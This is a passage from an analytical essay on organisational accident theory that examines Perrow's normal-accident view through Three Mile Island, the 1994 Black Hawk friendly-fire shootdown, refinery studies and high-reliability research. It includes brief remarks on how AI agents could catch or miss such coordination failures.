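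Much of the evidence for this view is in Perrow's 1981 article. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant near Toledo, Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators also cut back the emergency water when they saw the pressuriser filling. (Perrow writes that its pressure was rising, but it was the water level that rose.) The reactor was running at only about 9 per cent of capacity, and the operators soon found and isolated the faulty valve, before the core was damaged.

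Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer named Kelly to investigate. When he returned, he gave a seminar on the mistake and wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with similar equipment. His superior, Dunn, circulated the warning, but only one engineer replied, and he had misunderstood it. The memo then went to the customer service division, which dealt with anything that might interrupt a plant's operation, including a full pressuriser. Karrasch, who received it there, said he had passed it to two subordinates, but neither remembered seeing it. Meanwhile, the training department assured the engineers that it already taught operators not to cut back the water during a leak.

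Months later a colleague called Walters met Karrasch at the water cooler and asked about the memo. Karrasch replied, roughly, that there was no problem. Walters could not tell whether Karrasch meant that the pressuriser would not fill up or that the core would not be uncovered, and did not pursue the matter. After Three Mile Island, the company quickly sent the warning to all the plants.

A warning also came from outside the company. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which was considering buying a similar reactor, described in a long memo how operators might respond to a filling pressuriser by leaving the core without enough water. The NRC received the memo in November 1977, acknowledged it and did nothing further. Babcock & Wilcox received it in April 1978 and replied nine months later, two months before the Three Mile Island accident, that it had already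 considered these matters. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, calls the response to Davis-Besse the most notorious of the industry's blind spots.

These warnings are hard to reconcile with some of what Perrow wrote. In 1981 he wrote that the accident "was not a preventable one". In *Accidents, Normal* he wrote that designers had not conceived of steam giving operators misleading information, but Michelson, Kelly and Dunn had between them described almost exactly that.

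### What can be said for Perrow

Perrow knew about the warnings and thought they supported his argument. Kemeny's commission saw a failure of communication at Babcock & Wilcox. Karrasch denied this and said that the memo had a low priority, below the work that new NRC standards had forced on his office. Perrow agreed with Karrasch. He wrote that everyone at the company had done what they were supposed to do, and that the priority looked wrong only afterwards. Before the accident, the memo was one warning among the 2,000 or so reports that utilities filed every year.

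This argument defends a clerk with 2,000 reports to read better than it defends Babcock & Wilcox. Kelly and Dunn had already picked out this event, explained the danger and kept asking for a decision. The company only had to send a letter to the plants. Still, Perrow could answer that busy organisations often mislay such letters, and that better management would reduce the number but not eliminate it. He and Hopkins may be closer on this point than they seem, since both describe an organisation in which a warning got lost. Hopkins thinks managers could have prevented this, while Perrow doubts that they can do so every time.

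Perrow also argues that the warning would have helped only if the operators had known what kind of accident they were in, which even the experts who hurried to the site did not know soon enough. But the warning need not have required a diagnosis. The letter could have told operators to leave the emergency water running until the temperature and pressure together showed that the coolant was not boiling. They could have followed that rule while still believing that the relief valve was closed. The rule would sometimes have filled the pressuriser unnecessarily, which costs money and carries its own risk to the pipes. Somebody therefore had to decide which danger was worse, and Dunn's group and the customer service division were each worried about a different one.

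Perrow's best reply is that, under his definition, the people in charge at the time are the only ones who must fail to understand the interaction. An engineer in Tennessee can therefore anticipate an accident that still baffles the operators in a Pennsylvania control room. Three Mile Island fits that part of the definition well, but it does not follow that the accident was inevitable. Davis-Besse shows that people could have anticipated this combination of failures, and that some had. This leaves the more modest claim that some other combination, which nobody has anticipated, will occur at some plant.

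### Hindsight and the cases nobody studies

Anyone who tells the story of an accident already knows which signals mattered. The hot pipe and the water in the reactor building stand out in the account above because it omits nearly all of the hundred-odd other alarms that were going off in the control room at the same time. Searching for warnings afterwards has the same bias, because an investigator can find a forerunner of almost any accident in an industry that files thousands of reports. Davis-Besse is stronger evidence than most such forerunners, since it involved the same manufacturer, the same kind of valve failure and the same mistaken response.

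Investigators also have interests. Babcock & Wilcox, which stood to lose sales and lawsuits, attributed the accident to operator error. The National Academies book attributed it to machinery that was hard to handle, poorly trained or incompetent operators, and regulation that had made managers complacent. Perrow wanted to illustrate a theory. They largely agreed on the physical sequence but disagreed about which of its conditions to call the cause.

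Perrow complained that nobody investigates plants that had the same conditions but no accident, and his complaint applies to Three Mile Island, his own best case. Davis-Besse is a partial exception because Kelly investigated it, and comparing the two plants is more informative than studying either alone. Operators at both plants mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water, so that mistake was not enough to melt a core. Davis-Besse was running at low power, which left less heat to remove, and its operators found the stuck-open valve sooner. Two plants are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

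One well-documented accident can disprove a general claim. Three Mile Island showed that a full pressuriser does not guarantee a covered core and that a few ordinary faults can defeat backups. But a single accident is not enough to estimate how often this happens. That would require records of every time a relief valve stuck open at a comparable plant, including the uneventful cases, showing what the panel indicated, whether the crew cut back the water and how long they took to find the leak.

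## The 1994 shootdown of two Black Hawk helicopters

On 14 April 1994, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, even though the weather was clear, the crews were experienced and a radar aircraft was watching the area. Several groups of controllers each knew a different part of the situation, and their models conflicted with one another as well as with the facts. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, the operators shared one control room and one mistaken model of the reactor.

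### The interception

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel, to protect Kurdish refugees. Air Force fighters patrolled this no-fly zone, and Army Black Hawk helicopters carried officials and supplies inside it. An AWACS (Airborne Warning and Control System), a radar aircraft with a crew of controllers, flew over Turkey and directed the traffic.

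Two Black Hawks entered the zone at about 9.20 that morning and landed at Zakhu, just inside it. Half an hour later they left for Irbil, much deeper in the zone. About an hour after the helicopters had entered, two F-15 fighters arrived to search the zone for hostile aircraft. Within two minutes the lead pilot's radar picked up a low, slow-flying aircraft. He queried it electronically and got no friendly reply. When he reported the contact, an AWACS controller told him the radar showed nothing there. He called again, and a controller confirmed radar returns at that spot but did not mention that they might be friendly.

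Each pilot then flew past once to look. According to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a General Accounting Office (GAO) review for Congress, the lead pilot said he looked for three to four seconds and the wingman said he looked for two to three. The lead pilot checked a book of silhouettes and identified the helicopters as Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq flew. He asked the wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered "Tally two". The lead pilot took this as agreement, but the wingman later testified that he had meant only that he saw two helicopters. A military judge who investigated thought the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before he heard the answer, in which case its ambiguity made little difference. Each fighter fired one missile and destroyed one helicopter.

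### Equipment that worked

Leveson, Allen and Storey conclude in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that every physical component worked as intended, except perhaps the identification system. A fighter using this system sends a radio query, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically with a code. One mode used different codes inside and outside the zone, and the helicopters were transmitting the outside code. The president of the Air Force's accident board blamed the missing reply on the wrong code. But Air Force specialists who later studied the settings the pilots described found that the fighters should have displayed a reply on some of the attempts, whatever the code. A separate encrypted mode showed a friendly reply for about a second, which the lead pilot attributed to a fault. GAO could not explain why that reply did not continue.

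Meanwhile the AWACS was receiving the helicopters' replies, intermittently from about seven minutes before the shootdown, then more frequently, and then without a break for two minutes. In the last two minutes the fighters and helicopters were too close together on the screens for the crew to tell them apart. Electronic evidence that the helicopters were friendly was therefore available on the AWACS, whose crew was talking to the fighters.

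The radios also worked, but the F-15s had new anti-jamming radios and the Black Hawks did not, so the crews could talk to each other only if the F-15 pilots switched to an ordinary mode. The standing orders for the zone required this for several types of aircraft with older radios, but did not include Black Hawks.

### What each controller believed

| Controller | Belief | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| F-15 pilots | No friendly helicopters are in the zone | Two had entered an hour earlier |
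| Helicopter crews | Our code and radio frequency are right for the zone | Both were for flights outside it |
| AWACS controller for aircraft on their way to the zone | The helicopters are near the border | They were deep inside |
| Command officer aboard the AWACS | The pilots will ask me before they attack | They did not ask |
| Commander of the operation | All the fighter pilots receive the helicopter schedules | Only the F-16 pilots did |

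The F-15 pilots had good reason to think no friendly aircraft were in the zone, because the orders barred allied aircraft from entering until fighters had searched it. Commanders had made an official exception for the helicopters, which flew to Zakhu often, but nobody told the F-15 pilots. Rafferty, Stanton and Walker (2009), in *Fratricide*, found that the pilots knew a Black Hawk might fly that day. They assumed it could not be there yet, and took the AWACS crew's lack of updates to mean that no friendly aircraft had arrived.

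Rafferty and colleagues describe how each later signal strengthened this belief, from the first report of an empty radar screen to the missing electronic reply. Some of the evidence was less independent than it looked. The day's flight schedule listed the helicopters' flying times only "as required", and the morning briefing did not cover them, both because the Air Force did not know the Army's plans that early. Since the two omissions had the same cause, the second added no evidence to the first.

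The pilots' look at the helicopters should have corrected the mistake. But they had trained with Army photographs taken from the ground, an angle of little use to someone flying above. None of the photographs showed the extra fuel tanks that these Black Hawks carried on stub wings, which made them resemble armed Hinds. The lead pilot told GAO that he had seen no Iraqi flag and had assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq, though he conceded that they could have been Syrian or Iranian. American allies in the region also flew Hinds, so even correctly identifying a Hind would not have shown that it was hostile.

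The helicopter crews did not know that the zone had its own code. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used the outside code there and that nobody had corrected them. Helicopter crews also stayed on the outside radio frequency. The general commanding the operation testified that his staff had described this to him as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the new radios. The measure could work only if the F-15 pilots' procedures also changed. Six months before the accident, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radars onto them too often and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but they did not get the radios until after the accident.

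On the AWACS, one controller handled aircraft travelling to and from the zone and a second handled aircraft inside it. The first controller should have handed the helicopters over to the second when they crossed the border, but AWACS crews had stopped doing this for helicopters. Leveson and colleagues suggest that two handovers seemed wasteful for aircraft that usually crossed the border only briefly. As a result, the second controller, who was responsible for the F-15s, did not know about the helicopters. When the Black Hawk pilots reported that they were leaving Zakhu for "Lima", a code name for Irbil, the first controller did not know the name or look it up. After the accident he found the list of code names in another section of the aircraft.

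Mountains then hid the helicopters from the radar, and the letter H that marked them on the screens was no longer attached to a track. An officer in the surveillance section put an arrow on the screen of the senior director, who supervised the controllers, to ask about it. The director did not respond, and the arrow vanished after 60 seconds. The crew later removed the H. At his court-martial, where he was acquitted, the director explained that the crew had assumed the helicopters had landed and did not want to show a wrong position to commanders on the ground, who were watching the same display. But removing the H was more misleading than leaving it in the wrong place would have been, because nothing on the screen then reminded anyone of the helicopters.

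When the fighters reported an unknown aircraft, the controllers and the surveillance section each thought tracking it was the other's job. Surveillance staff told investigators that they covered only the area south of the 36th parallel. The controllers said that surveillance tracked unknown aircraft everywhere, which was correct under Air Force regulations. Leveson and colleagues cannot tell whether this was a real misunderstanding, since the witnesses faced possible courts-martial. The crew was flying together for the first time and had done one simulator session instead of two. That session used out-of-date maps and a list of friendly aircraft that left out Black Hawks. Two experienced instructors were aboard to help, but one was taking a break in the galley and the other was napping.

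The command officer represented the air commanders on the AWACS, and the orders required pilots to report to him when they intercepted an unidentified aircraft. He heard the lead pilot identify the helicopters and began to wonder whether they were bait for an Iraqi trap. He testified that he had not expected the pilots to attack so quickly. A week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored another command officer's order to break off an interception, and the director of air operations had told their representative that the command officer's word was final. After the accident, senior officers still disagreed about who could have stopped the attack. The accident board's report quoted a former air commander as saying that the command officer had no decision-making authority, which GAO found was wrong.

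The general commanding the operation, Jeffrey Pilkington, had checked for himself. He often flew in the helicopters as a passenger, and the AWACS seemed to be monitoring them well. He also flew F-16s and saw helicopter schedules at the F-16 pilots' briefings, so he assumed that every squadron received them. His observations were accurate, but the F-16 squadron was an exception. Its leader had made a special effort to get the schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. F-15 pilots did not fly such missions, and their leader had not asked for the schedules.

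### Snook's practical drift

Snook, an Army officer and organisational researcher who had been a victim of friendly fire, studied the shootdown in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). He attributes it to practical drift, the slow separation of everyday practice from written procedure. Planners write strict rules for units that they expect to depend closely on one another. On most days the units hardly affect each other, so each adjusts the rules to suit its own work, and nothing goes wrong. When the units do depend on each other, each acts on its own habits while expecting the others to follow the written rules.

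The F-15 pilots expected the zone to be empty because the written rule required it to be. The AWACS crews habitually did not hand over helicopters, and the helicopter crews had their habit with the code. The coalition had flown for more than 1,000 days without a major accident, which gave all of them reason to think these habits were safe.

Practical drift resembles the migration towards danger that Rasmussen described, but in Snook's version each unit's habit can be harmless by itself, and the danger comes from the mismatch between the habits of two units. An inspector who visited the helicopter detachment, the AWACS crews and the F-15 squadron separately could therefore have found nothing alarming.

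Leveson and colleagues also describe accepted practice moving away from written procedure, but they disagree with Snook about why the helicopters were not handed over from one AWACS controller to the other. Snook attributes this to a terminal failure that separated the two controllers, who normally sat side by side. Leveson and colleagues reply that the first controller normally kept the helicopters even when the two sat together.

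The control analysis also looks for causes further up the hierarchy, where drift is a weaker explanation. Nobody had written a procedure for controlling helicopters inside the zone, so the crews had no rule to drift from, and an official exception let the helicopters in early. When commanders reorganised the operation in 1991, they abolished the post that coordinated the Army's helicopters with the Air Force, without creating another channel or updating the operations plan. This was a clear case of asynchronous evolution. The Army's daily reports on helicopter flights arrived too late for the next day's schedule, and there was no procedure for sending them to the Air Force planners. Snook's idea of drift explains the crews' habits, but the control analysis better explains the cases where information had no route to the people who needed it.

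### How well the case fits Perrow

Perrow discusses the shootdown in *Accidents, Normal*, drawing on Snook's book, and treats practical drift as an addition to his own theory. The case has much in common with a system accident. One Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes, most of which would have been harmless on an ordinary day. They combined in a way that nobody in the air understood in time.

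The coupling is harder to reconcile with his theory, because the pilots had time. The mission director, who oversaw the flights from the ground, told GAO that the fighters could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled, and still caught the slow helicopters before they crossed the 36th parallel. Officials also told GAO that the orders were meant to slow such encounters so that commanders could check. Pilkington thought the pilots hurried partly because two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later, and the F-16 pilots, their rivals, had made the operation's only previous fighter shootdown. As with the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, the system had slack and people removed it.

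The interaction was also partly foreseen. Friendly fire is a well-known hazard, and the helicopter pilots had complained about the fighters that might attack them. As at Three Mile Island, some people had seen the danger, but the people who had to act that morning had not.

### Other methods applied to the same accident

Researchers have used the shootdown to compare ways of analysing accidents because the official record is so large. Rafferty and colleagues applied EAST (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork), which combines seven techniques for mapping tasks, communication and knowledge. They divided the morning into eleven phases and recorded who knew what in each. In the first phases, before the helicopters entered the zone, their mission was not among the key pieces of information in the system. They also counted 386 operations, of which 322 were sending or receiving a message.

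Coordination also scored about 1.9 out of 3 in the EAST analysis, and Rafferty and colleagues suggest that low coordination may have helped cause the accident. But they don't give a score for an ordinary day in the zone, so readers can't tell whether 1.9 was unusually low.

Blane, Rafferty and Stanton (2012), in *Human Factors Analysis of Accidents in System of Systems*, compared EAST with STAMP, AcciMap and HFACS on eleven criteria. AcciMap diagrams the causes at each level of an organisation, and HFACS sorts human errors and the conditions behind them into standard categories. The researchers judged EAST the best, but Stanton helped to develop it, and the comparison rests on their own judgements. Ladkin and Stuphorn, in *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort*, used Why-Because Analysis, which links two events only if the second would not have happened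 without the first. They began from the accident board's executive summary, so their analysis depends on the work of a board whose findings GAO later corrected in several places.

All these methods also depend on what the pilots said. The lead pilot forgot to switch on his cockpit recorder, both pilots were under investigation for negligent homicide, and their explanations changed in the week after the shootdown. The methods can organise such testimony but cannot establish whether the lead pilot was deceived by the fuel tanks or was eager to shoot.

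### What one better-informed person could have prevented

The AWACS controller who had spoken to the helicopters was best placed to prevent the accident. GAO writes that the AWACS crew knew the Black Hawks were in the area. Leveson and colleagues think that perhaps only this controller did, and that he had their position wrong. Even without their position, he could have told the controller who was talking to the F-15s that two friendly helicopters were somewhere in the zone, which would have given the pilots a strong reason to look again. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Multiple Errors’ Cited in Iraq Copter Tragedy* (1994) judged that passing this on "almost certainly would have prevented the tragedy". The crew was supposed to relay helicopter movements to other aircraft, and following that rule would have been enough, even if nobody on board understood what the F-15 pilots believed.

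An F-15 pilot who knew about the exception for helicopters could probably have prevented the shootdown too, because he would have expected to find friendly aircraft. The wingman told GAO that, in hindsight, they should have made another pass.

Better-informed helicopter crews could have done much less to prevent the shootdown. Even the wrong code should have produced a reply on the fighters' screens, so the right one might not have produced one either. Even on the right frequency, the crews could not have spoken to the fighter pilots, who were using the anti-jamming mode. They also could not hear the fighter pilots discussing them, so they had no sign that they needed to identify themselves.

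GAO says it is difficult to predict whether the outcome would have changed if the pilots had contacted the command officer directly. He may not have known about the helicopters either. But answering the pilots would have taken time, and somebody on the AWACS might have noticed the friendly replies in those few extra minutes.

Commanders could have supplied most of the missing information cheaply and in advance. Within a day of the accident, they began putting helicopter flight times on the daily schedule. They also gave the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters, and painted white stripes on the rotor blades so that pilots could recognise them from above. But as with the missing water gauge at Three Mile Island, they chose these measures after they knew which of the many gaps had mattered.

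An AI agent's chances of catching the mistake would have depended on what information it had. A program on the AWACS with access to the crew's radio calls and identification data could have compared the F-15 pilot's reported contact with the friendly replies from the same place. A program in the fighter's cockpit would have had roughly the same information as the pilots, including the rule that no allied aircraft enters before the search. To do better than they did, it would have had to recognize that the lack of an update from the AWACS did not mean the zone was empty, and then ask a direct question. Several agents sharing a company's systems would face the radar crew's problem. An agent that knows a recovery procedure depends on a folder may have no reason to mention it, because it does not know that another agent believes the folder is unused.

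## Studies of refineries, nuclear forces and aircraft carriers

Three Mile Island and the Black Hawk shootdown are well documented, but two accidents cannot show whether complex, tightly coupled systems have more accidents than other systems. To find out, researchers have to compare many systems and judge how complex and tightly coupled each one is before they look at its accident record.

Leveson and colleagues quote a footnote to Perrow's chart in which he conceded that he might have placed some systems on it according to a rough idea of how often they had accidents. Someone who knows that air traffic control causes few accidents may assume it cannot be very complex, and then look for evidence of that. Perrow thought a proper test would need systems he had not examined and more rigorous concepts.

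### Seventy refineries

Frederick Wolf attempted such a test on American oil refineries, in a doctoral dissertation of 2000 and in later papers. According to Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, Wolf described each refinery as a set of units, links and nodes. The units are the separate processes, the links are the pipes between them, and the nodes are the points where pipes and units meet and where operators monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. Wolf used the numbers of each to estimate the maximum number of states the refinery could be in, and this was his index of interactive complexity.

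Such an index rises very quickly as components are added. Ten valves that can each be open or closed have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. The index depends on the layout of the plant, so knowing a refinery's accident record cannot influence it. Wolf therefore avoided the circularity that worried Perrow.

Sammarco reports that highly complex, tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous materials, fires and explosions. Wolf's *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) describes its study as a robust test in a field that had very few.

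Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied 70 refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's available resources and its accidental releases (p = .01). He concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. A refinery short of money can run with fewer staff and less slack than a richer one doing the same job.

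A p-value of .01 means that chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong in about one sample in a hundred. It does not measure the size of the effect. In a simple correlation across 70 plants, a factor with a coefficient of about 0.31 reaches that level but accounts for less than a tenth of the variation between plants. "Validated" is a strong word for such a result, even if the actual effect was somewhat larger.

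*Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, which covers the same number of refineries over the same five years, reports the same link after controlling for complexity and coupling. It also links available resources to the rate of worker injuries and illnesses. Surprisingly, neither outcome was related to how much a refinery invested in health, safety and environmental equipment. One explanation is that spare resources help with whatever goes wrong, whereas a piece of safety equipment helps with one kind of trouble. Another is that refineries with bad records had to spend more on safety, which would hide any benefit of the spending. Data of this kind cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

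The refinery studies cover only one industry, which is both a strength and a weakness. Perrow's chart gives each industry a single position, so it doesn't distinguish one refinery from another. If refineries differ in complexity and coupling, and the difference matters, then Leveson is right that the particular design matters more than the type of technology. The results are good evidence for Perrow's two dimensions but weaker evidence for his conclusion that society should abandon certain technologies.

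### More pipes, more leaks

A larger refinery could have more releases without any of the interactions Perrow had in mind. Suppose each pipe has one chance in 1,000 of leaking in a year. A refinery with 200 pipes should expect a leak every five years, and one with 2,000 pipes should expect two a year. Each leak would be a component failure accident. Wolf's index also rises with the number of pipes, so the index and the leaks would rise together even if no two failures combined. Perrow's theory specifically predicts more system accidents, but Wolf counted reportable releases whatever their cause.

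After the Bhopal disaster, Congress required American plants that hold dangerous amounts of listed chemicals to report their accidents over the previous five years. *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry* (Kleindorfer, Belke and colleagues, 2003) describes the resulting database, which covers more than 15,000 plants. In the first round of reports, 1,173 plants (7.7 per cent) reported at least one accident.

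Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007), in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, summarise several analyses of these reports. Fewer than 3 per cent of plants with under ten employees had an accident in the five years, compared with nearly 30 per cent of plants with about 1,000. The share of plants with an accident also rose with a measure of how hazardous their chemicals were, from under 4 per cent at the low end to about 40 per cent in the middle and nearly all at the top.

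That measure partly reflects complexity, though Kleindorfer and colleagues did not design it to. For each chemical, they counted how many times the legal threshold must double to reach the largest amount on site, then added up the counts. A plant that stores one chemical at 32 times its threshold scores 5, and so does a plant that stores five chemicals at twice their thresholds. Perrow would expect the second plant to have more system accidents, because its five chemicals might meet in a pipe or a drain. Comparing plants with equal scores but different numbers of chemicals would therefore be a reasonable test of his theory.

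Plants covered by the federal rules on process safety had a much higher risk than other plants, and size and hazard explained only about half of the difference. Complexity may explain some of the rest. Regulators may also have correctly identified plants that were dangerous in ways the measures of size and hazard don't capture.

The database gives some support to Wolf's point about money. Among 2,023 plants whose owners published complete accounts, each doubling of the parent company's debt-to-equity ratio was associated with a 12 per cent higher risk of injury, and each additional billion dollars of sales with about a 2 per cent lower risk of accident. Kleindorfer and colleagues explain the link with debt by incentives, since a heavily indebted company has less to lose from an accident that its creditors will largely pay for. The figures would also fit Wolf's explanation, that a company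 short of money cuts its slack.

These figures don't cover what the people running the plants knew. *A systemic approach to accident prevention* comes closer by sorting accidents in several industries by the kind of control error involved. In the chemical industry, feedback errors were a core condition in every combination of errors that led to many deaths, many injuries or large losses. In most of the combinations that led to milder accidents, the absence of feedback errors was a core condition. This supports Leveson's emphasis on feedback, but only as an explanation of why some accidents become severe. The comparison included only accidents, so it cannot show how often feedback is just as bad when no accident occurs.

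### Near misses with nuclear weapons

Perrow also put nuclear weapons, aircraft and military early warning in the complex, tightly coupled corner of his chart. Leveson and colleagues object that accident records do not match the chart. They note that nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than 60 years, that commercial aircraft have a remarkably low accident rate, and that mining, which is fairly low on the chart, has always been dangerous. They also cite the high accident rates of oil refineries and chemical plants, which they count as manufacturing and therefore place in the safest corner. But *Accidents, Normal* lists chemical plants among the complex, tightly coupled systems, so that example does not work. Mining is not a strong counterexample either, because a mine can have many component failure accidents without a system accident.

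Leveson and colleagues make a stronger argument when they ask what kind of accident the chart is supposed to predict. Perrow noted that bakeries transform materials, as chemical plants do, and attributed bakeries' safety to their linear interactions. Leveson and colleagues reply that a bakery could have a very complicated design and still not explode, because nothing in it releases much energy or poison. It makes sense to compare the likelihood of accidents only between systems that could suffer the same kind of loss.

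The absence of accidental detonations is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of one were 5 per cent every year, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of having none in 60 years. The record therefore makes a yearly risk much above 5 per cent unlikely, but it is too short to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one in a million, which is an enormous difference for nuclear weapons.

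In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used near misses in the United States' handling of its nuclear weapons to compare Perrow's theory with the more optimistic theory of high reliability organisations. Leveson and colleagues call the book a masterful collection of horrendous near misses. They add that a reader could take it as evidence of how lucky the country was, which is Perrow's view, or of how well its defences worked, which is the optimists' view.

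Numbers alone do not show which of these readings is right. Suppose the last safeguard stopped all of 30 near misses. A safeguard that fails one time in ten would do this only about 4 per cent of the time, so the record is evidence against a failure rate that high. But a safeguard that fails one time in 100 would do it 74 per cent of the time, and one that fails one time in 1,000 would do it 97 per cent of the time, so the record does little to show which of these two the country has.

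Analysts would learn more from near misses by sorting them according to what kept each one from becoming an accident, and counting how many independent defences remained each time, than by simply counting the incidents. At NORAD, independent satellites and radar that designers had provided exposed the false warning of attack, so the incident is some evidence that the defences were sound. At Davis-Besse, the core survived partly because the reactor happened to be running at low power, which nobody had planned as a safeguard.

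### Watching organisations that rarely fail

Perrow and Sagan studied failures and near failures. From the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that did dangerous work and seldom had disasters. They observed two aircraft carriers, American air traffic control and electricity grid operators, among others, and called them high reliability organisations.

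The researchers saw organisations that seemed to have Perrow's dangerous combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. By their account, a carrier has an extreme variety of parts, its units depend closely on one another, and its main activities run in cycles of seconds. Yet serious accidents were rare. The researchers attributed this to how people worked. Leaders agreed that safety and performance were both top priorities. People learned from small mishaps as well as from accidents, and they duplicated important checks. On a carrier, for instance, at least three people control the setting of the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft, and the officer in charge of flight operations oversees them.

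They also combined central and local authority, which Perrow had thought impossible. In routine work people followed the chain of command, but in a crisis decisions moved to whoever had the relevant knowledge. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini reported that even the lowest-ranking sailor could call off a landing. They argued that if an organisation can work like this every day, accidents in complex and tightly coupled systems are not inevitable.

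### The reply that carriers are loosely coupled

Dulac and colleagues answer that the Berkeley group chose systems that are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control is loosely coupled by design, and a carrier in peacetime can delay its aircraft or send them elsewhere. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that these organisations had "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". In a system that is complex by Perrow's definition, nobody can have such knowledge. Dulac and colleagues conclude that the good records of these simple, loosely coupled systems seem to support Perrow.

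Their contrasting example is the space shuttle. Foam had been breaking off its fuel tank during launches for two decades, and engineers still did not fully understand why. The shuttle also had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, counting those with a backup, and NASA had issued over 3,000 waivers allowing flights despite unresolved problems with these components. A rule that people must understand everything before operating a system would have grounded the shuttle permanently.

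The organisations in the Berkeley studies also had unusually few reasons to take risks. A carrier on exercise can cancel flying in bad weather with little consequence, and safety is the main purpose of air traffic control. In war, a carrier's crew has other goals. Dulac and colleagues found no statistics comparing carriers' accidents in peace and in war, so they rely on individual cases, such as that of the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner. Because the *Vincennes* was not a carrier, the case provides little evidence of how well carrier crews perform in combat.

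A more serious problem is how the researchers chose their organisations. Roberts proposed counting how many times an organisation could have had a catastrophe and did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any organisation still in business would qualify. An airport with 1,000 landings a day would qualify even if one aircraft crashed every day, because it would still have more than 360,000 safe landings a year. By the same test, an AI agent that deletes 10,000 files a day would qualify within days, even if one of those files had been the only copy of something the company needed.

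Leveson and colleagues add that studying only organisations with good records cannot show that their practices produced those records. If carriers with bad records also duplicated their checks and let sailors call off landings, those practices would not explain the difference in records. Perrow makes the same objection to accident investigators.

### When local decisions are safe

Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor's power to call off a landing is a special case. The sailor can only move the situation towards a state known to be safe, and a carrier usually operates in nearly empty airspace. The sailor therefore needs to recognise a bad approach, but not to know what the rest of the fleet is doing.

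The same action is riskier at a busy airport. A pilot who abandons a landing and climbs away avoids one danger but may meet an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. This had already led to several near misses when Leveson and colleagues wrote. Neither the pilot nor any single controller could see enough to prevent them, so the airport had to change its procedures or its runways.

Designers can use this distinction when they decide what an AI agent may do on its own. An agent needs to know very little to decline to delete a folder, because declining usually leaves the company in a safe state. But stopping is not always safe, as the accident at the English reactor showed. An agent that halts a recovery halfway may leave two databases inconsistent with each other.

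### What can be said for the field researchers

The reply treats loose coupling and full knowledge as facts about carriers and air traffic control that made them easy to run. But La Porte and Consolini described a "drive for technical predictability" that had *resulted* in stable, well-understood processes. On their account, people worked to acquire the knowledge and had to keep working to retain it. Slack also takes work, since controllers must constantly maintain the spacing between aircraft against pressure to fit in more flights. The F-15 pilots over Iraq also had slack, but they gave it up by hurrying.

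Perrow's classification also gave the Berkeley group some justification for choosing aviation. *Accidents, Normal* lists the air transport system, including traffic control and airfields, among complex and tightly coupled systems. Elsewhere, Perrow wrote that engineers and managers had made air traffic control simpler and more loosely coupled. A researcher could reasonably have chosen aviation as a hard case and then been told, once it proved safe, that it had been an easy one.

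Dulac and colleagues also treat the carriers inconsistently. They attribute the carriers' safety to their simplicity, but they also write that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities. They attribute those accidents to the difficulty of the pilot's task, which would make them component failure accidents. That may be correct, but then the carriers' safety record is neither clearly good nor clearly relevant to system accidents.

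Both schools accept that complexity and tight coupling can produce system accidents, but they disagree about whether organisations can keep preventing them. Leveson and colleagues propose to settle such questions one design at a time, by examining the connections within a system instead of the industry it belongs to. Wolf's finding on resources suggests a link between the schools. If managers can tighten a refinery's coupling by cutting its budget, the way they run it partly determines where it belongs on Perrow's chart. The Berkeley group would then be describing how an organisation stays in a safer part of the chart, and Perrow would be right about what happens to one that leaves it.

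### Measuring complexity and coupling

Hopkins criticised Perrow's theory before he rejected its explanation of Three Mile Island. Sammarco quotes Hopkins's 1999 complaints about "ill-defined concepts" and the lack of criteria for measuring complexity and coupling. Leveson and colleagues agree, and note that engineers distinguish several kinds of each. Two parts may be coupled in time, because one must act soon after the other, or through data, because one reads what the other writes. An agent and a recovery procedure that use the same folder are always coupled through data, but they are closely coupled in time only during an outage.

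Sammarco, an engineer who studied mine safety, tried to find a way to measure the complexity of computer systems before they were built. He drew a system's requirements as a network in which an arrow connects two variables if one depends on the other. He then used the network to quantify three features from Perrow's list. The number of independent paths represented how interconnected the system was, the number of arrows leaving a variable represented common-mode connections, and the number arriving at a variable represented controls that interact.

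To test whether these counts reflected users' experience, Sammarco built a simulated office-light controller in a simpler and a more complex version. Thirty-two volunteers used both, half in each order, and rated each from 1 to 5. He excluded four volunteers who had given almost everything top marks although the observers' notes suggested otherwise. Five of his 15 measures were related to the ratings.

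| Median rating, three tasks | Complex version | Simple version |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 2.4 to 2.6 | 4.4 to 5.0 |
| Observable | 3.8 to 4.1 | 4.4 to 5.0 |
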